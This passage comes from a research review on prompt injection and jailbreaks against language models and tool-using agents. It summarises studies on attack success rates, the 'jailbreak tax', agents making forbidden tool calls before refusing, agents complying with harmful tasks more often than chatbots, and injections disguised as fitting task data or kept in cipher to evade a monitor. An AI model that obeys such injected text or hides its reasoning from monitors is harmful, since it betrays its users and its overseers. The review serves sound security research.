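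The difference in scoring doesn't explain these lower rates. Liu and colleagues compared the model's output with the correct answer to the injected task, whereas Cui and colleagues required only that the output be relevant to the injected task and not a refusal, which should have given higher rates. This looser criterion may, however, have widened the gap between applications and classic tasks, because a long conversational reply is more likely to touch on the injected topic than a short verdict. The judge's errors are a smaller concern, because they could produce a gap of 20 percentage points only if they were much more common for one kind of target task.

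A difference between the models is more plausible. When a model follows nearly every injection, the target task can make little difference. GPT-4 was close to that point in Liu and colleagues' tests, with an average ASV between 0.73 and 0.76 for every target task. Differences between target tasks appeared once the researchers made injection harder. They tried three changes to the prompt: marking where the data begins and ends, repeating the target instruction after the data, and warning the model about malicious instructions.

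| Target task | ASV, no protection | Data marked off | Instruction repeated | Warning added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Grammar correction | 0.73 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.45 |
| Five label tasks (range) | 0.74–0.76 | 0.36–0.65 | 0.26–0.65 | 0.13–0.48 |

Summarisation stayed almost as vulnerable as before, while every label task became safer. This supports the idea that a ceiling on scores hid differences between tasks in the unprotected test. It doesn't show that free text kept summarisation vulnerable, because grammar correction also produces free text and its ASV fell about as much as the label tasks' did. Summarisation also didn't stand out under the defences that rewrote the data or broke up its words.

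Prompt length might also explain the difference. The average logarithm of prompt length was 7.05 for the applications and 4.76 for the classic tasks. If these are natural logarithms, the application prompts were typically about ten times as long. Cui and colleagues didn't lengthen the classic prompts or shorten the application prompts, so the two groups differed in both length and breadth of purpose.

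The sample of classic tasks was also small. Cui and colleagues used one input for each of the seven tasks, whereas Liu and colleagues used 100 texts per task. Thousands of attacks on one spam message give a precise estimate for that message, but another message might be easier or harder to hijack. The gap persisted across four models, but all four were tested on the same seven inputs, so it could still depend on which inputs were chosen.

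The study by Cui and colleagues is good evidence that broad chatbots are easier to divert than narrow tools, but it doesn't show that free text is easier to attack than labels. Two of the seven classic tasks, summarisation and grammar correction, require free text, and the study doesn't report a separate average for them. The label tasks also let the model write more than a label. In the spam example, Llama 3 gave its verdict and then wrote a paragraph explaining it, so it had room to do the attacker's task as well.

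### Changing only the form of the answer

A direct test would keep the content, the model, the attack and the success criterion fixed, and change only whether the model answers with a label or in free text. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done this. The closest is by Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, who tested GPT-4o-mini on computer security logs. An attacker can write into these logs, because they record things like the web address that a visitor requested. The model had to label each log, summarise it, or recommend a response. Each condition used 200 synthetic logs, 120 of them malicious, and the injections tried to make the malicious ones look harmless. With no defence, the attacks succeeded as follows:

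| Attack class | Label | Summary | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct order to disregard instructions | 0% | 7% | 9% |
| False claim of authority | 68% | 49% | 34% |
| Imitation of the system's own formatting | 17% | 96% | 39% |
| Instruction disguised as encoded text | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 21% | 38% | 21% |

Summaries were the most vulnerable on average. Imitated formatting worked better on summaries than on labels, but a false claim of authority worked better on labels, though by a much smaller amount. Neither difference is likely to be chance, since the margins of error are about 7 to 9 percentage points. A researcher who tested only one of these attacks would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

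The success criterion also differed between labels and summaries. A label counted as a success for the attacker only if it was "benign", while a summary counted if it followed the injected instruction, left out the intrusion or ended with a harmless verdict. Pandey and Bhujang also report how often the summaries explicitly labelled a malicious log benign. For imitated formatting, that figure was 0%, so summaries look either far more vulnerable than labels or not vulnerable at all, depending on the criterion. The 0% is doubtful, because in their printed example of a successful attack, the summary describes the log as classified benign. The model's ordinary errors probably don't fully explain the 96% either. Summaries of logs with the disguised instruction never met the same broad criterion, so the model seldom missed an intrusion without an effective injection.

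One part of the study comes closer to changing only the format. Pandey and Bhujang used a prompt that marked the log fields as untrusted, first with free answers and then with the output forced into a fixed template. For summaries, the template cut average success from 31% to 16%. For labels, which were already short, average success rose from 8% to 12%, and the success rate of false claims of authority rose from 15% to 33%. The template may have lowered success for summaries without making the model harder to mislead, because it leaves no room for omissions or softened descriptions and so removes many replies from *S* however the model interprets the log.

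*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) found smaller differences between tasks in 3,000 attacks on six kinds of industrial document work. Attacks succeeded least often on customs classification (59.0%) and most often on quality inspection and generating standard product descriptions (both 70.4%). They succeeded equally often on classifying chemical hazards and predicting maintenance needs (64.0%). The attacker's goal mattered more. Attacks that aimed to falsify information succeeded 74–97% of the time depending on the task, while attempts to override the task succeeded 36–58% of the time.

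Reviews of scientific papers hold the content fixed in another way, because a single response contains both a score and free text. The evidence is mixed. Keuper found clear effects on most models' ratings but little effect on the summaries within the reviews. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) found that injections both raised scores and reduced the number of negative remarks. The effect varied widely even on one model. With injections, GPT-4o-mini raised the scores of 96.43% of the initially low-scoring papers from one conference, but only 25.84% of those from another. Where a model's answers vary between runs, some low scores would rise on a second run even without an injection. The model also writes the score and the text together, so one can influence the other, and we can't tell from these reviews how injections would affect a model that produced only one of them.

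Two other findings complicate comparisons between output formats. *ToolHazard* (2026) reports substantially higher attack success when tools return free text than when they return structured data. If a classifier reads database fields and a summary writer reads emails, a difference in attack success may therefore come from the input rather than the output format. *The Format Tax* (2026) found that, with no attacker present, requiring structured output made most of the open-weight models it tested less accurate, and that letting them reason freely first recovered most of the loss. An experiment on formats therefore needs a run without attacks in each format, or it may count ordinary mistakes as successful injections.

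## Is a jailbroken model still useful to the attacker?

Many jailbreak tests label a reply to a harmful request only as "refused" or "complied", though the reply can run to several pages. But an attacker who wants working instructions or a finished task gains little from a model that agrees to help and then gets the job wrong.

### Agreeing without helping

Some automated attacks search for text that makes a model open its reply with an agreeing phrase. *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes two such attacks, GCG and AutoDAN. The search targets only the opening, so it can succeed even if the rest of the reply is useless.

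Many early papers counted any reply without an explicit refusal as a successful attack. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) showed in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* that this could be misleading. An earlier paper had reported a 43% success rate against GPT-4 from translating requests into Scots Gaelic, but when Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce it, the replies were generally vacuous or incoherent.

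Their benchmark, StrongREJECT, has 313 forbidden requests and a grader that scores how much each reply would help the attacker. The grader is a language model that makes three judgments: whether the reply is a refusal (1 or 0), how specific it is, and how convincing it is. The last two run from 1 to 5, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Then

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2.

Refusals and compliant replies with no usable content both score 0. A reply rated 3 for specificity and 5 for convincingness has rescaled ratings of 0.5 and 1, so it scores (0.5 + 1) / 2 = 0.75.

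Souly and colleagues compared several graders with human ratings of 1,361 replies. Searching for refusal phrases overstated the average score by 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1, while their own grader overstated it by 0.01. For attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo, the phrase search's ranking had a correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking, so the attacks it ranked higher tended to be less useful.

"A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks" tests the hypothesis that jailbreaks make models less able as well as more willing, using two experiments to separate these effects. The first applied 37 jailbreak methods to forbidden requests and sent them to Dolphin, a model already trained not to refuse, so any difference in its scores had to come from ability. The second applied the same methods to harmless multiple-choice questions and sent them to GPT-4o. In both experiments, the methods that were best at overcoming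 refusals in ordinary models tended to lower performance the most.

StrongREJECT corrected the worst error in the earlier scoring, but a convincing reply can still be wrong. In one of Nikolić and colleagues' examples, a jailbroken model explained its solution to an arithmetic problem in detail, but got one intermediate step wrong and answered 7 kilograms instead of 20. A grader that can't do the arithmetic might rate that reply highly.

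### The jailbreak tax

Nikolić and colleagues avoided the need to judge plausibility by using questions with known answers. They call the loss of ability the jailbreak tax. Write BaseUtil for the share of questions the model answers correctly when nothing makes it refuse, and JailUtil for the share of correct answers among the jailbroken replies that aren't refusals. Then

jailbreak tax = (BaseUtil − JailUtil) / BaseUtil.

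Suppose a model normally gets 80 of 100 questions right. Under a jailbreak it refuses 50 of them, answers the other 50, and gets 30 of those right. JailUtil is 30/50, or 60%, and the tax is (80 − 60) / 80 = 25%. The calculation leaves out the 50 refusals because the attack success rate already covers them.

It is hard to test whether a jailbroken model is still useful by asking it harmful questions, because few people can tell a good bomb design from a bad one, and researchers outside the labs seldom have a version of the model without refusals to compare against. Nikolić and colleagues therefore made models refuse harmless biology and mathematics questions in three ways: forbidding the topic in the system prompt, training the models on examples of refusals, or rewording arithmetic problems to be about crimes so that the model's existing safety training would make it refuse. They also wrote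 versions of the reworded problems about unicorns and magic potions, to check that strange wording alone wasn't causing errors.

The loss of accuracy varied between attacks, reaching 92% in the worst case. On Llama 3.1 70B with a system prompt that forbade it to answer, adding a contrary instruction to that prompt caused no loss, which shows that making the model refuse had not damaged its knowledge. Retraining the model to answer again reduced accuracy only slightly, as did many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with examples of an assistant answering forbidden questions. PAIR, in which a second model keeps rewriting the request until the target answers, cut the model's accuracy on grade-school mathematics by 91%.

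Attacks with similar success rates often reduced accuracy by very different amounts, so the success rate did not predict how useful the answers were. Losses were not consistently larger on harder mathematics. PAIR reduced accuracy by more than 80% on the most difficult competition problems, slightly less than on the grade-school ones. Losses were smaller for Claude 3.5 Haiku on the crime-themed problems, where PAIR and a related attack overcame refusals more than 99% of the time and the largest drop in accuracy was 26%.

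PAIR's result seems to conflict with the earlier scoring, in which Souly and colleagues found PAIR to be one of the most effective attacks. Both findings may be right, because a request for general advice can survive a lot of rewriting, while an arithmetic problem has one answer, and a small change in how the model reads the problem can make its answer wrong. But Nikolić and colleagues told the rewriting model not to change the question itself, so altered questions shouldn't be the main cause. Alternatively, jailbroken replies on open-ended topics may also contain many errors that a grader looking for specific and convincing text doesn't catch.

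### Stronger models lose less, at least on multiple choice

The largest recent study, Anthropic's *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models. The researchers ran the strongest model, Opus 4.6, both normally and at maximum thinking effort. Most of the jailbreaks came from people paid or recruited to attack real safeguards, and 19 of the 28 hide the request in some kind of cipher. The questions came from five science benchmarks, mainly in biology. The researchers tried ten ways of prompting for an answer, such as asking the model to decode the text first, and kept the best result for each jailbreak on each benchmark. They gave the unattacked model the same advantage.

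The mean relative loss in accuracy was 33.1% for Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, and 7.7% for Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking. The table gives accuracy without a jailbreak, then average accuracy under the jailbreaks.

| Benchmark | Haiku 4.5 | Relative loss | Opus 4.6, maximum thinking | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 64.6% → 39.1% | 39% | 92.4% → 87.3% | 6% |
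| WMDP Bio (biosecurity knowledge) | 82.2% → 55.1% | 33% | 89.9% → 87.8% | 2% |
| VCT Text (virology) | 47.9% → 32.7% | 32% | 71.9% → 67.4% | 6% |
| ProtocolQA (laboratory protocols) | 53.7% → 37.5% | 30% | 66.7% → 66.7% | 0% |
| CloningScenarios (multi-step DNA work) | 57.6% → 39.7% | 31% | 97.0% → 73.2% | 25% |

Most of the remaining loss for Opus 4.6 comes from CloningScenarios, and without that benchmark its average loss would be about 3.5%. CloningScenarios appears to be very small, since all the unattacked scores on it are multiples of 1/33 and the 97.0% would be 32 correct answers out of 33. The 7.7% therefore depends heavily on a few dozen questions.

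Much of the improvement came from decoding. In the transcripts Zhu and colleagues read from three of the models, success at decoding the cipher strongly predicted success on the question, and Opus 4.5 could decode several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. Longer jailbreaks also reduced performance more, with a correlation of 0.69 between the number of tokens (word fragments) a jailbreak added and the loss it caused. Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking lost only about 2% of its accuracy under the strongest known attack on deployed safeguards.

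Jailbreaks reduced accuracy more on questions that need reasoning than on questions that need recall. Zhu and colleagues ranked the benchmarks by how much each model's score rose when it could reason before answering. The average gain was 25 percentage points on GPQA Diamond and only 1 on WMDP Bio. Across all the models, jailbroken versions lost 21.8% of their accuracy on GPQA Diamond and 12.0% on WMDP Bio. Zhu and colleagues treat the pattern as suggestive because they had only five benchmarks, which also differ in subject and length. On CloningScenarios, for example, the median jailbreak added almost 16,000 tokens, about seven times as many as on any other benchmark, so the large loss of accuracy there could reflect the amount of encoded text.

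All five benchmarks were multiple choice, so this study, too, measured retained ability with labels. That format can hide a loss because a model that has understood nothing can still guess. WMDP has four options per question, so guessing scores 25%, and Haiku 4.5 would lose only about 70% of its normal accuracy if it guessed every answer. The grade-school mathematics problems in Nikolić and colleagues' study require a number, which is much harder to guess, and losses on them passed 90%.

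The answer options can also help the model. In half of the ten prompting methods, the model first reasoned about the jailbroken question and then received the options in plain text. A model that had decoded only part of the question could use them to work out what the question was about. An attacker who wants a complete laboratory plan has no such options to provide, so the model would have to produce every step itself. The high scores show that Opus 4.6 can still recognise correct answers through most of these jailbreaks, but they are weaker evidence that it can write correct plans.

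### Why the two studies disagree about stronger models

Nikolić and colleagues found no such benefit in more capable models. For most attacks, the tax was about as high on Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) as on the versions with 8 and 70 billion. On the largest version, the attacks that succeeded most often tended to have a slightly higher tax.

The attacks probably explain much of the difference. Zhu and colleagues used fixed templates and ciphers, and a stronger model can decode a cipher. None of their 28 jailbreaks resembles PAIR, which wraps the request in a new story each time. Being better at decoding ciphers gives a model no obvious advantage with PAIR. The models also differ. Llama 3.1 405B scored only slightly above the 70B version on ordinary questions (82.8% against 79.2% on WMDP), so the comparison covered a narrower range of ability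 than one would expect from the parameter counts.

The two teams also calculated the loss differently. Zhu and colleagues divided the jailbroken model's accuracy on the whole benchmark by its normal accuracy, so refusals and unreadable answers counted as wrong. If a jailbroken model refused half the questions and answered the rest as well as usual, Zhu's formula would give a loss of 50% and Nikolić's would give zero. Refusals may have been rare because the questions were harmless, but they could still account for some of the loss on Haiku 4.5.

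Zhu and colleagues measured the loss of ability from each of the 28 jailbreaks, whether or not it would get past Anthropic's safeguards. Most of them don't defeat the classifiers Anthropic now runs, which are separate models that screen requests and replies, so an attacker whose attempt is blocked can't use whatever ability the model retains. Zhu and colleagues still seem right to advise developers not to argue that a model is safe because jailbreaks will make it less capable, unless they have tested that model with those jailbreaks on the task in question.

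### A first test on an agent

After testing jailbreaks on multiple-choice questions, Zhu and colleagues tested them on a biology agent in an appendix. The agent had to complete open-ended research tasks by calling tools, delegating work to subagents (further copies of the model) and writing a final answer. They used a version of Opus 4.6 trained to be helpful without refusing, so that refusals would not affect the scores, and ran nine jailbreaks with 30 tasks per condition.

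The agent scored 58.6% without a jailbreak and about 35% on average under the nine jailbreaks, a mean relative loss of 40%. Zhu and colleagues report a loss of 8–15% for the same model on single questions. The mildest jailbreak, a simple letter substitution, reduced the agent's score by 1.7%, while the worst, which buries the request in a long series of examples, reduced it by 75.6%. The other seven each reduced it by more than 10%.

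When they reused the existing jailbreak templates unchanged, the agent decoded its instructions once and then did everything else in plain text, which a monitor watching the agent would have caught. They therefore told the agent to keep its reasoning and its messages to subagents in cipher throughout, and gave it examples. The agent complied only partly, keeping between 27.5% and 76.5% of its turns encoded, depending on the cipher.

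This makes the 40% hard to interpret, since it could be too high or too low. An agent that stayed fully in cipher would probably have done worse, because it would have had to reason entirely in an awkward code. A more skilled attacker might have found an adaptation that hurt performance less. For one of the nine, Zhu and colleagues think the attack text displaced the task's instructions rather than reducing the model's ability, and an attacker could presumably fix that. They call the results preliminary.

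But the cipher problem can't be the whole explanation, because the four jailbreaks without ciphers also caused large losses. This test introduced open-ended answers, tools and more steps at the same time, and any of them could have contributed. Zhu and colleagues suggest that small reasoning errors compound over many steps, but they didn't test this.

Results on an older benchmark, *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024), were much more favorable to attackers. The benchmark has 110 harmful tasks for agents, each requiring two to eight different tools, and a harmless version of each task. In one harmful task, the agent must find a forger and order a fake passport by email. In the harmless version, it reports a lost passport to a consulate. The harm score gives partial credit for each requirement met, such as calling the right tools in order. Code checks most requirements,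 and an LLM judge checks only narrow points, such as whether the email asks for the passport.

The researchers adapted a chatbot jailbreak template, changing little except its references to answer formats. In runs the agent didn't refuse, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 81.9% on the harmful tasks and 82.0% on the harmless versions. GPT-4o scored 84.2% on the harmful tasks and 89.9% on the harmless ones, a drop of about 6%. The drop for GPT-4o mini was about 13%.

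AgentHarm's tasks are easy by design, and its simulated tools return tidy results. The template was also written in plain language, so the agent had nothing to decode. The biology tasks were hard enough that Opus 4.6 scored only 58.6% without an attack, so a distraction was more likely to turn success into failure. An attacker who wants an agent to send a few abusive messages should expect little loss of capability, but one who wants help with difficult research and has to hide the whole project from a monitor may lose a lot.

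### Do refusals in chat carry over to agents?

A loss of ability matters only once the model complies, and agents often comply more readily than chatbots. Andriushchenko and colleagues rewrote tasks from eight of their 11 harm categories as chat requests that needed no tools, then compared how often four models refused each version.

| Model | No jailbreak: chat | No jailbreak: agent | Template: chat | Template: agent |
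|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72.7% | 50.0% | 31.8% | 9.1% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 88.6% | 81.8% | 72.7% | 90.9% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 93.2% | 86.4% | 100% | 68.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95.5% | 88.6% | 72.7% | 29.5% |

Agents refused less often in every comparison except Claude 3 Haiku under the template. Without a jailbreak, the difference was about seven percentage points for the Claude models and 23 for GPT-4o. The rewritten requests don't match the originals exactly, so some of the smaller differences may come from the wording.

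The gap was wider for browser agents. *Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents* (Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2025; first released in 2024) introduced BrowserART, a set of 100 harmful tasks for agents that operate a web browser. GPT-4o attempted 12% of the harmful behaviours as a chatbot and 74% as a browser agent, with no jailbreak in either case. When people reworded the requests to get around refusals, the agent attempted 98%. Other agents attempted fewer, including one built on Claude 3 Opus, which attempted 11% of the direct requests and 40% of the reworded ones.

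Kumar and colleagues looked for the cause by adding parts of the agent's set-up to the chat version. Placing a web page of about 25,000 tokens before the request weakened refusals only in Gemini 1.5. Giving the models tools, without the rest of the browser set-up, made little difference. They suggest that developers had trained models to refuse in chat and in simple tool calls, but not in full agent work. An agent also had up to ten steps per task in which to comply, and some wrote a refusal at one step but carried on with the task at a later one. The study's figures count attempts, however, and don't measure whether the agent would have caused the intended harm.

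Later work found a change in the same direction for other kinds of agent. According to *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025), a web agent went along with 46.6% of malicious tasks, while its underlying model refused all of them when used alone. That figure comes from the research behind Capital One's *Why are web AI agents more vulnerable than standalone LLMs?*. The survey also describes tests in which turning a model into a coding agent multiplied the attack success rate by 1.6 on average. The rate reached about 75% when the agent worked in a codebase with many files, but at most a third of the outputs ran as written.

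### Newer models with tools

*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six more recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on requests to misuse records in fields such as medicine, finance and law. All six sometimes refused a request in their final message after already making a forbidden tool call. Even when the system prompt told the model to check that each action was authorised, this happened in 219 runs, about 5% of the roughly 4,500 attack runs planned with that prompt.

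In some of these runs, the attacker would have gained little. Cartagena and Teixeira counted a refusal only if the final message contained none of the personal data they had planted. The user therefore never saw the result of a forbidden database query, but if the forbidden call exported a document, the export had already happened by the time the model refused. Many of their scenarios also treat any call to a data tool as forbidden, so a model that read the records and then stopped because they were private would count as having failed.

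Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, matched the requests more closely. They wrote each of 384 harmful requests in a chat version and in versions for a model with tools, then checked the tool calls with fixed rules, such as one that catches a call lacking a required approval. The middle column of the table gives the share of requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe call once the model had tools. The last column gives the same share when the system prompt included safety reminders.

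| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call with tools | With safety reminders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 39% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 23% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 11% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 3% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 4% |

Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-70B refused equally often in chat, but Qwen3-14B made unsafe tool calls more than twice as often. Refusals in chat partly carried over to tool use. The published rates imply that Llama-3.1-70B made an unsafe call for about 48% of the requests it had answered in chat, compared with 23% of those it had refused. For Qwen3-14B the two figures were about 62% and 52%, so its chat refusals were a much weaker predictor of what it would do with tools.

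Command R 7B's low rate is partly due to how seldom it calls tools. It called a tool for only 11% of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe. It also used tools for just 40% of harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama-3.1-70B. A model that seldom uses its tools will look safe by this measure, but it will also be a poor agent.

Gupta and colleagues then looked inside the models for a signal that separates harmful from harmless requests and is linked to refusing. In four of the five models, the signal was weaker when tools were present. Restoring it to its chat level stopped between 13% and 90% of the unsafe calls, depending on the model, mostly because the model then called no tool. The weaker signal therefore accounts for part of the gap. Wording may account for some of the rest, since only the tool versions of the requests named specific tools. This difference in wording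 could also explain why Kumar and colleagues saw little change when they only made tools available.

These five are fairly small open models, and results for larger ones depend heavily on the set-up. In *AgentHarm*, GPT-4o refused 48.9% of harmful tasks with no jailbreak. In *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026), GPT-4o and GPT-5 never refused harmful tasks until the researchers added an explicit safety check and made refusal one of the actions the agent could choose, after which refusals rose above 90%. The earlier lack of refusals may partly reflect the agent having no proper way to decline. Without those changes, GPT-4o's harm score was only 0.31, so it fell far short of doing everything the attacker asked even though it never refused. *Delegated Misalignment* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most cautious of six models that included GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, refused 59% of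 49 hazardous tasks when working alone. That test had no chat version for comparison, so it shows that refusals are incomplete but not that agent work weakened them.

### Weaker refusals against lost ability

If *r* is the share of runs that a model refuses and *q* is its average score on the others, the attacker can expect a score of roughly

(1 − *r*) × *q*.

For GPT-4o under AgentHarm's template, this gives (1 − 0.136) × 0.842, or 72.7%, which matches the reported harm score. Moving from a chatbot to an agent tends to help the attacker by lowering *r*, but it may also lower *q*, which reduces the harm score.

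Whether the drop in refusals outweighs the loss of ability depends on how often the model refused as a chatbot. Under the template, GPT-4o answered 68.2% of harmful requests in chat and went along with 90.9% as an agent. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the figures were 27.3% and 70.5%. If moving to an agent also raised the loss of ability from 8–15% to 40%, as in Zhu and colleagues' test, the attacker would get about 6–13% less out of GPT-4o as an agent than as a chatbot, but about 70–80% more out of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This is only an illustration, because it combines refusals and losses from different models and tasks. It also treats a good answer and a completed task as equally valuable, although a completed task saves the attacker the work of carrying out the advice.

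The calculation probably overstates the agent's defences, because it assumes the attacker needs a jailbreak in both settings. If an agent accepts a plainly worded harmful request, no jailbreak reduces its ability. GPT-4o attempted 74% of the BrowserART tasks when Kumar and colleagues asked it directly. On the AgentHarm tasks it accepted without a jailbreak, it scored 90.1%, compared with 89.9% on the harmless versions. Where refusal training is the only obstacle, agents' weaker refusals seem to matter more than the ability lost to jailbreaking.

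The balance may be different where the developer has added classifiers or monitors, because a plain request no longer works and the attacker has to disguise both the request and the agent's later steps. Zhu and colleagues tried to imitate this situation, and this is where a 40% loss might apply. Such defenses cover a narrower set of dangers than the fraud and harassment in AgentHarm, chiefly help with biological weapons and similar topics.

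Attackers can also make up for the model's lost ability by trying again. When Andriushchenko and colleagues ran each jailbroken task five times and kept the best result, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's harm score rose from 65.1% to 79.7% and GPT-4o's from 70.7% to 83.7%. The benchmark's grader picked the best run, but an attacker without expert knowledge might not recognise it, especially in a subject like biology, where a wrong plan can look right. Repeated attempts are also riskier with real tools than in a simulation, since a failed run may have sent an email or alerted the victim.

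## Do injections work on agents that use tools?

When the user is honest, an attacker needs an indirect injection. The injection must divert the agent from its current task and get it to make specific tool calls, such as a transfer to a particular bank account. Recent tests measured success rates from below 1% to above 90%, depending on the model, the attack, the number of attempts and the kind of agent.

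### How AgentDojo tests an agent

Each case in AgentDojo pairs a user task with an injected task in one of the four simulated workplaces. In the bank, for example, the user asks the agent to pay a bill saved in a file, while the attacker wants it to send as much money as possible to another account. The first version, from 2024, had 97 user tasks and 629 pairs, and the current version has 949 pairs.

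The simulator fills the workplace with harmless emails, transactions and calendar entries, and leaves gaps for the attack text in places where an outsider could write. Every user task comes with a list of the tool calls that solve it, so Debenedetti and colleagues knew which data the agent would have to read. The agent works on the user's request until it gives a final answer. One program then checks whether the user's task is done, and another checks whether the attacker's is.

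Under these checks, a partly successful attack counts as a failure. In one travel case, the attacker wants the agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and email the user's personal details to an outsider. GPT-4o often did one of the two but never both, so its ASR for that task was 0%.

An agent can also have a low ASR because it is too incompetent to carry out the attacker's task. In the 2024 tests, more capable models were easier to attack, and Debenedetti and colleagues attributed this to weaker models failing at the attacker's task even after the injection had worked. To control for this, AgentDojo can give the agent the attacker's task as an ordinary request, with no other task. Dividing the ASR by the agent's success rate on these requests would adjust for incompetence, as it did for Liu and colleagues' results. The ASRs below do not include this adjustment.

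The strongest single attack in the 2024 tests was a handwritten message telling the agent to do something else first. On GPT-4o, it succeeded in 47.7% of cases when it used the right names for the user and the model, but in only about 23% when either name was wrong. Success reached 92% in the chat workspace, where the attacker controls much of the text the tools return. The same kind of message succeeds much less often on some newer models, such as GPT-5-nano, where the rate is about 1%.

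### Two jailbreak methods as injections

Hofer and colleagues tested whether automated jailbreak methods also work as injections in AgentDojo. They adapted two methods, GCG and TAP, and used 80 task pairs, made by combining five user tasks with four injected tasks in each workplace. GCG, which searches for text that makes a model agree, needs access to the model's weights. Here it changed fragments of text around the attacker's request. TAP only needs to query the agent. One language model writes attack texts, another scores the agent's responses, and the first rewrites the most promising texts.

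Both methods also had a universal version, which surrounds any request with the same text. The researchers tuned this text on 18 task pairs at once, so an attacker could use it without knowing what the user would ask for. They ran every search four times and tried each resulting attack six times on the agent. GPT-5 wrote the TAP attacks in the table. For the GCG attacks on GPT-5, the researchers reused attacks from open-weight models, because GPT-5's weights are not public.

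| Attack | ASR on Qwen3-4B | ASR on GPT-5 | GPT-5 task pairs broken at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, single task | 23.0% | under 1% | – |
| GCG, universal | 24.1% | under 1% | – |
| TAP, single task | 44.6% | 4.5% | about 14% |
| TAP, universal | 45.2% | 4.7% | 30% |

An unoptimised instruction worked about 11% of the time on Qwen3-4B, so both methods helped. Tuning a text for one task pair worked no better than tuning it for many.

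On GPT-5, the universal TAP attacks succeeded in only 4.7% of runs but broke 30% of the task pairs at least once in 24 runs per pair. If every pair had been equally vulnerable and the runs independent, the attacks would have broken about 68% of the pairs, so the successes were concentrated in a minority of them. On the pairs they broke, the attacks worked about 16% of the time (4.7 ÷ 0.30). The single-task attacks broke about half as many pairs but worked about twice as often on those pairs.

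Hofer and colleagues contrast their best result on Qwen3-4B, 45.2%, with the rates above 80% that jailbreak papers often report. They attribute the gap to the difficulty of getting an agent to make exact tool calls. That is plausible, but the studies also differ in the model, the attacker's goal and the grader. Jailbreak papers often rely on a judge that reads the reply, and on Qwen3-4B the LLM judge that guided TAP passed nearly twice as many attacks as the state check. Some of the gap could therefore come from stricter scoring.

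### Why orders failed on GPT-5

Many of the attacks that worked on Qwen3-4B were commands that included a claim of administrator authority or a statement that the earlier conversation was over. These often succeeded on the first try. GPT-5 tended to ignore such commands and continue with the user's task. It also often responded to an injection by asking for more details, even when the attack text included instructions not to, which stops any attack that depends on the agent acting alone.

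The attacks that succeeded on GPT-5 fitted the user's task. In one case, the user wanted the agent to handle a bill, and the attack text looked like the bill's payment details. GPT-5 identified the account number as odd and requested confirmation, but it still included the attacker's details in its plan. In another case, the user wanted a new calendar event, and the attack presented deleting a file as a step the calendar software required first.

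An order to abandon the user's task conflicts with what the user asked for, and the model can use that conflict to recognize the attack. Payment details don't conflict with a request to pay a bill, since a genuine bill would contain them. The bill attack is closer to planting false evidence than to giving a command, as are the hidden lists of skills found in real résumés. An agent trained to ignore every instruction it finds in a document could therefore still pay the wrong account. However, Hofer and colleagues base this explanation on reading successful examples, and didn't compare orders with text that fits the user's request on the same tasks.

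The researchers also tested the universal attacks in a travel agency, which they had left out of training, and the results support the same conclusion. On Qwen3-4B, the universal TAP attacks did nearly as well there as on the training tasks. On GPT-5, they kept working on new combinations of tasks from the workplaces used in training but scored 0% in the travel agency. If success on GPT-5 depends on fitting the task, an attack tuned on emails and payments would be unlikely to work on a hotel booking. But the 0% comes from only four universal attacks, and the travel agency's tasks may be harder to attack, since plain instructions almost never worked there either.

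### Attacks from a small open model

An attacker who can't query GPT-5 freely might develop attacks on a small open model and reuse them on GPT-5. To test whether attacks transfer this way, Hofer and colleagues took GCG attacks that had worked on Qwen3-4B and ran them on seven other models, using 20 task pairs.

| Model | ASR, single-task attacks | ASR, universal attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
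| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 2% | under 2% |

The attacks kept about half of their effectiveness on a Qwen model almost 60 times larger, but lost nearly all of it on GPT-5-mini. A model's family therefore mattered more than its size. The test covered only GCG, which produces largely meaningless strings tuned to one model's weights, so it provides little evidence about whether readable attacks transfer.

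### Stronger attacks raise the rates

Low success rates on agents might only show that the attacks were weak, and some of Hofer and colleagues' results support this. The universal TAP attacks had a 4.7% success rate on GPT-5 when GPT-5 wrote them, but 0.4% when GPT-5-mini did. GPT-5-mini sometimes refused to write attacks, and even after the researchers changed its instructions to reduce this, about 23% of outcomes were still empty texts or refusals. GCG's gradients gave it no clear advantage over random substitutions in the two workplaces where the researchers compared them.

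Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026), in *Learning to Inject*, used reinforcement learning to train a small model to write attacks. The model tries many attacks, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. In AgentDojo an attack either succeeds or fails, so at first almost every attack scores zero and the model learns nothing. Chen and colleagues therefore had another model compare each new attack with the best one so far, which gives even failed attacks different scores.

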